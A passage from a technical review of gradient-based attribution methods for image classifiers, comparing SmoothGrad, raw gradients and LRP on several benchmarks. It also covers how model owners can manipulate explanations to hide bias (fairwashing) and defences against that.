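| STL-10 | Highest-scored 10% | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, SmoothGrad's lowest-scored pixels were at least as informative as its highest-scored ones. This makes sense because the sign of a gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. The black patches around a panda's eyes may be strong evidence for "panda", but brightening them lowers the score, so they get negative values. Important pixels can therefore appear at both ends of the ranking in a signed map.

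SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient on all three datasets when the test kept the highest-scored pixels. But a retrained network can learn from any information in those pixels, whether or not the original network used it. The pixels SmoothGrad scores highest may be easier to learn from if they form connected patches.

Cai and colleagues also retrained only the final classification layer, to stay closer to the original network. With the highest-scored tenth of the pixels, SmoothGrad reached 74.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 59.2% for the raw gradient, and 23.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.8%. The two were nearly equal on STL-10. When they instead removed the pixels with the largest scores regardless of sign, the raw gradient did slightly better on all three datasets, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Correcting for the sign therefore doesn't show that SmoothGrad is better.

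The tests by Cai and colleagues ranked Integrated Gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the raw gradient last. They also count this ranking in the tests' favour because they had expected it on theoretical grounds, but that reasoning is circular if the tests are meant to find out which method is best.

### Localisation, pixel flipping and sensitivity

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 565 ImageNet images with hand-labelled object outlines. SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies of each image, with 20% noise. The comparison also includes LRP-γ, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

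| Measure | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | LRP-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.361 | 0.706 | 0.873 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 8.08 | 7.02 | 6.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.290 | 0.597 | 0.300 |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.08 |

The pointing game counts how often the highest-scored pixel lies on the object. Pixel flipping replaces pixels in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's output falls. Maximum sensitivity measures stability as the largest change in the map over a sample of slightly altered images. A deliberate attack might find a larger change.

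Of these, only pixel flipping tests faithfulness. It relies on the idea, stated in *NoiseGrad* (2021), that removing important features should make the model perform worse. The pointing game instead tests whether the map agrees with a person's outline of the object. If a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score poorly. A program that outlines objects without using the network would get a perfect score.

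Localisation can improve while faithfulness gets worse. Tuning the paper's own method for localisation raised the share of attribution on the object from 0.509 to 0.711 but worsened its pixel-flipping score from 6.97 to 7.48. Stability is also a poor substitute for faithfulness, since some of the maps with the highest certification rates localised no better than chance.

SmoothGrad improved on the raw gradient in all three tests, including pixel flipping, so smoothing seems to have made the maps more faithful on this network by that definition. But LRP-γ did even better in about a fourteenth of the time.

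These results also show that the frequency measure of Mehrpanah and colleagues can miss large effects of smoothing. That measure changed by less than 1% on a ViT-B/16, while in these results smoothing nearly doubled how often the top pixel landed on the object. Different noise levels may explain part of the difference.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the choice of σ

Both pixel flipping and SmoothGrad run the network on images unlike those in its training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%, so the images still contained much of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it. SmoothGrad's noise is usually milder, but the gradient at a noisy copy of an image may still reflect how the network reacts to noise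 more than how it recognises the object.

A simple check is to count how many noisy copies keep the original predicted class. If most don't, the map mainly describes the network's behaviour on images it can't recognise. Keeping pixel values within their permitted range, as AdaptGrad does, doesn't solve this, because an image can be unfamiliar even if every pixel value is valid. Training on noisy images helps but produces a different network.

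Zhou and colleagues call the noise level the crucial hyperparameter of SmoothGrad, but *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that the usual recommendation for setting it comes only from qualitative experiments.

We could instead choose $\sigma$ based on the size of the changes we want to understand. For a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, 15% noise ($\sigma=0.15$) has a typical length, $\sigma\sqrt d$, of about 58. To study changes of length 10, we would set $\sigma=10/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.026$.

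If we choose $\sigma$ by a benchmark score, the choice depends on how the benchmark is designed. If we minimise infidelity under Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation $\tau$, the best choice is always $\sigma=\tau$, because $\nabla f_\tau(x)$ is the optimal attribution for that test. If we maximise the pointing-game score, we favour noise levels that move the map onto the object, even when the network relies on the background. Showing maps at several noise levels is more informative, because if a feature ranks highly in all of them, its rank doesn't depend on one choice of $\sigma$.

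### Models altered to mislead

A model's owner can change it so that its explanations mislead. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) describes how someone who doesn't want to remove a bias could supply innocent-looking explanations instead, which is called fairwashing. Users may not notice, because they tend to trust an algorithm even when its explanations are wrong or random.

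Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this by fine-tuning trained networks. They added a second term to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L_0$:

$$\mathcal L_0+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{map}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{map}}$ is low when the attribution maps are misleading, for example when they highlight the edge of the image. The altered networks kept most of their accuracy.

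Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this is possible. Real data fill only a small part of the input space, and a model's owner can change its behaviour elsewhere without affecting any real prediction. Suppose that two features of a loan application always have the same value, so $x_1=x_2$, and that the model is $f(x)=x_1$, where $x_1$ is a sensitive attribute. For any number $k$, the model

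$$\tilde f(x)=x_1+k(x_2-x_1)$$

gives every real applicant the same output as $f$, but its gradient is $(1-k,\,k)$. With $k=1$, the sensitive attribute gets a score of zero. SmoothGrad returns the same map at every noise level because $\tilde f$ is linear.

A certificate against input changes can't reveal a mismatch between $\tilde f$ and $f$, because it applies only to $\tilde f$. The map of $\tilde f$ is the same at every input, so the certificate holds for input changes of any size.

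Smoothing does help against one kind of alteration. If the outputs of $f$ and $\tilde f$ never differ by more than $\eta$ at any input, applying Stein's lemma to their difference gives

$$\|\nabla\tilde f_\sigma(x)-\nabla f_\sigma(x)\|\le0.80\,\frac{\eta}{\sigma}.$$

Adding a small, rapid oscillation to a model's output can therefore change its raw gradient completely but has little effect on SmoothGrad. But the condition also covers noisy inputs, and a dishonest owner only has to preserve the outputs on real inputs.

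*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) combines a biased model, a harmless model and a detector that distinguishes real inputs from artificial ones. Real inputs go to the biased model and artificial inputs to the harmless one. LIME and SHAP query mostly artificial inputs, so they explain the harmless model.

The same construction would work against SmoothGrad, and more noise would make it easier because the noisy copies would be easier to tell from real inputs. The raw gradient at the real input would still come from the biased model. Comparing $f(x)$ with $f_\sigma(x)$ could expose the deception only for applicants about whom the two models disagree.

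Anders and colleagues propose a defence that keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, the only such direction is $(1,1)$, and projecting the gradient onto it gives $(0.5,0.5)$ for every $k$, so the manipulation has no effect and the sensitive attribute gets half of the attribution. For images, the defence has to estimate these directions from data, and any error in the estimate allows some manipulation.
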